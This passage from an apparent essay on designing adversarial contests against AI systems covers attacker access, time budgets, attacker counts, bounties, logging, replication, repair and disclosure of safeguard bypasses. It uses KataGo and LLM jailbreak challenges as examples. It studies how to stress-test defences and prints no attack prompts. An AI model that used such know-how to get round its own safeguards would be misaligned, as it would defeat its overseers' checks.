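| Queries | Also see its predictions for any position | Was enough to find the cyclic attack | Assumes the attacker can get a working copy |
| Weights | Inspect and copy the network | Covers public or stolen systems | Developers may refuse or fear a leak |

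Researchers disagree about how much access to a system auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they need at least to see the system's outputs, and that tests of those outputs faithfully reflect how it behaves in use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) says this is too limited and argues that auditors should also have access to the system's internal workings.

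Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the system works, since a system that withstands informed attackers should also withstand uninformed ones. In their view, a developer may still keep something secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A network's weights are not easy to replace, because that means retraining it. I would therefore give attackers at least query access, and also the weights if the system is public or someone might steal it.

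Attackers have too little access if they spend most of their time reconstructing things the organisers could have given them. Schneier notes that most cryptanalysts never bother to analyse a system whose design is secret.

### 4. Set the time and computing budget

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that past exercises in attacking AI systems have given participants between thirty minutes and two weeks. A fixed time limit makes results easier to compare, while an open-ended contest is closer to an attack by a determined enemy. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in just a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

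Real attackers may put in more effort than any contest can pay for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests making up for this by giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a version of the system with looser defences.

Organisers can check whether attackers had enough time by plotting each attacker's successes against the time they spent, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does. If the curves are still rising at the end, the contest was too short. Anthropic's public test, for example, would have been too short if it had ended after five days.

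#### How many attackers?

Suppose that a share p of skilled attackers would find an exploit within the budget. If they work independently, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one find, this must be 5% or less, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole person.

| Share who would find it (p) | Attackers for a 95% chance | Attackers for a 70% chance | Chance that 20 attackers all miss it |
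|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 6 | 1% |
| 10% | 29 | 12 | 12% |
| 5% | 59 | 24 | 36% |
| 1% | 299 | 120 | 82% |

Engineers have long used this formula to test parts. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) traces it to telephone engineers checking shipments in the 1920s. Jose (2023) gives the same figure for manufacturing, where 59 samples without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the products are good.

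If 20 attackers find nothing, p could still be as high as 13.9% at this confidence level. (The two-sided intervals used earlier for match scores would give an upper limit of 16.8%.) At 13.9%, about 139 of the next 1,000 equally skilled attackers would succeed. If p were only 1%, about ten would, and any of them could publish the method for others to use.

The formula also assumes that the entrants resemble the attackers named in the claim. Testing a system against 59 beginners for an afternoon would provide little evidence about whether it could withstand experts who had a month.

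Attackers who pursue the same ideas are less likely to find an exploit than the same number working independently. Schneier asks whether ten people working 100 hours each add up to 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. Suppose 60 attackers form 12 teams of five, and the members of each team pursue the same idea. If each independent attacker has a 5% chance of finding the exploit, the 12 teams together have about a 46% chance, the same as 12 people working independently. Sixty independent attackers would have a 95% chance.

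A blind spot shared by all the attackers limits how much adding more of them can help. If there is a 30% chance that the exploit is something no such attacker would think to try, their chance of finding it can't exceed 70%.

Sharing does help when an exploit depends on several discoveries, as with the Dota 2 crowd described earlier. A sensible compromise is to have participants work separately for the first half of the contest and then pool what they have found.

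### 5. Pay for reproducible failures

A fixed fee guarantees payment, but participants earn the same whether or not they find failures. A prize rewards finding them, but experts may not want to risk working for nothing. Schneier calculated in 1998 that a $10,000 prize would cover only two weeks of a competent analyst's time at $125 an hour, and the analyst might not win the prize.

Organisers can combine base pay with a bounty for success, as *IH-Challenge* (2026) did for 127 people attacking a version of GPT-5 Mini trained to resist attacks. The bounty on each task type grew by $30 for every person assigned to attack it and usually reached $510, so it was larger where there was more competition.

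The payment rules also affect what people look for. Paying for every success can produce many copies of one trick, while paying only for the first gives people a reason to hide their progress. Gray Swan's agent challenge split its prize money among rewards for the number of successes, speed and first finds. People may also stop as soon as they qualify for payment. *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that its attackers qualified with answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and that they might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. A bonus for the most serious failure would give people a reason to keep going.

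### 6. Allow legal but odd tactics

The organisers should state that any legal tactic counts, however silly or unsporting it looks. Otherwise entrants may follow an unwritten rule, as Shin did against KataGo. Some limits are still necessary, for example to stop a pilot from ramming another aircraft. A short list of forbidden actions is better than a list of permitted ones, because the organisers cannot list tactics that nobody has thought of yet.

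The wording of the instructions given to attackers may matter too. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks on five language models, using 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. People may respond differently from the automated attacker, but organisers should at least publish the instructions they used.

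If every attempt looks like normal play, entrants probably feel less free than the rules allow. Entrants may also attack the scoring instead of the system, and *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that scoring was the weakest part of its test. Someone should check each win by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, and report scoring tricks separately. These tricks should not be discarded, because some expose real errors, as the pass attack on KataGo did.

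### 7. Log every attempt

Without a record of failed attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether people really tried. Recording only the successes is easier and protects the attackers' methods from rivals, but organisers can also protect those methods by recording every attempt and keeping the log sealed until the contest ends.

*IH-Challenge* reports that attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the hardened one. They made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the hardened one, so the drop in successes wasn't caused by people giving up sooner. Readers should be suspicious of a report that gives the number of successes without the number of attempts.

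### 8. Have others repeat the finding

The discoverer should first repeat the exploit in new games against the same version. Ten wins out of ten would put the attacker's win rate above 69%, by the method used earlier for match scores. Then someone else should try it from written instructions. If only the discoverer can make it work, they may just be very good at the game, or the instructions may leave out something important.

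Some exploits that a second person can't perform should still count, because they need fast reactions or a trained program, and a real attacker might have both. Organisers can report these separately, with the skill or equipment required.

### 9. Repair the system

A narrow repair, such as blocking one move or filtering one kind of message, is quick but easy to get around. Broader retraining may cover more variants, but it takes more resources and can make the system worse at its ordinary job. Carlini and colleagues therefore want developers to also report how the system performs when nobody is attacking it.

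The organisers should withhold some of the exploits from the developers and use them to test the repair. The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing similarly requires independent test data that developers never see (DoD, 2024). If the repaired system withstands the attacks the developers saw but not those withheld, the developers have fixed specific examples but not the underlying weakness.

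The manual covers much of this procedure, including tracking versions and recording unexpected outcomes, but it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until testing methods for them mature, so it doesn't apply to most of the systems discussed here. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, lists adversarial and continuous testing among its methods.

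### 10. Bring in fresh attackers

A good retest uses both the original attackers, who know the system and can adapt quickly, and new ones, who are less likely to share their blind spots. None of them should have worked on the repair. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends this separation to avoid shared blind spots.

Exploits may remain even if contestants find few new ones late in the first round. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) studies 35 programmes that pay people to find software flaws. It models each discovery as making the next one less likely, and argues that such programmes work by attracting a diverse crowd.

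Organisers can estimate how many exploits remain undiscovered by having two groups attack the same version separately. Suppose one group finds ten exploits, the other finds eight, and they have four in common. The second group found 40% of the first group's exploits. If its eight exploits are also 40% of the total, there are about 20. The groups found 14 between them, so about six remain. If they had only one exploit in common, the estimated total would be 80. These estimates are usually too low, because both groups tend to find the easy exploits.

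If the fresh attackers find nothing, the organisers have only failed to show that the system is broken, as Nasr and colleagues put it. They should repeat the test whenever the system or the likely attackers change.

### Objections to this kind of contest

The most obvious objection is cost. At Schneier's 1998 rate, two weeks' work from 59 experts would cost $590,000, and from 299 almost $3 million. That expense is reasonable for testing a fighter aircraft, but not a free Go program. Organisers with less money can begin with a trained adversary, test a narrower claim, or accept a 70% chance of finding the exploit, which would require 24 experts instead of 59 and cost $240,000. They should then report the weaker result rather than describe the system as robust.

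Publishing exploits can also help real attackers, though less if they would have found the same flaws anyway. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) examines how often different people find the same flaw in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Organisers can reduce the danger by telling the developers privately and setting a publication date that allows time for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, say that researchers who find ways around AI safeguards still lack a safe and reliable way to report them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has supported paying for such reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. If the contest tests a weapon, the organisers might publish the number of failures and keep the methods secret.

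Generous access is useful for finding weaknesses, even if, as critics may say, no real enemy would have so much. Their objection is a fair reason not to treat the contest's success rate as a forecast. Organisers can retest each exploit with less access and report the minimum it needs. For example, the cyclic attack can be carried out without any queries, although discovering it required them.

A contest full of tricks is a poor way to find out who plays better. Organisers who also want to know that should hold a separate match with the same version of the system, under rules both sides consider fair, and publish both results together.

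### A one-page reporting form

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist blindly, since a weak defence can satisfy every item on it. This form is for recording what happened, not for awarding a pass. Here it is for Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026:

| Entry | Shin Jin-seo against KataGo |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | KataGo can beat the top human player from two stones behind |
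| Opponent covered | One professional playing good Go |
| System | KataGo on four RTX 3090 cards; handicap mode unclear |
| Changes during the match | None reported |
| Access | Weights, since anyone can download KataGo |
| Time | Unlimited practice, then three games with five hours each plus overtime |
| People trying to exploit it | None |
| Reward | Money for each game and each win, and a car for two wins |
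| Odd tactics | Legal, but Shin avoided the known exploit |
| Attempts and failures | No attempted exploits; KataGo lost two of three games |
| Repeated by others | No |
| Repair and retest | None |
| What the result supports | Shin can beat KataGo with a two-stone start |
| What remains untested | Whether an attacker could beat this version from an even start |
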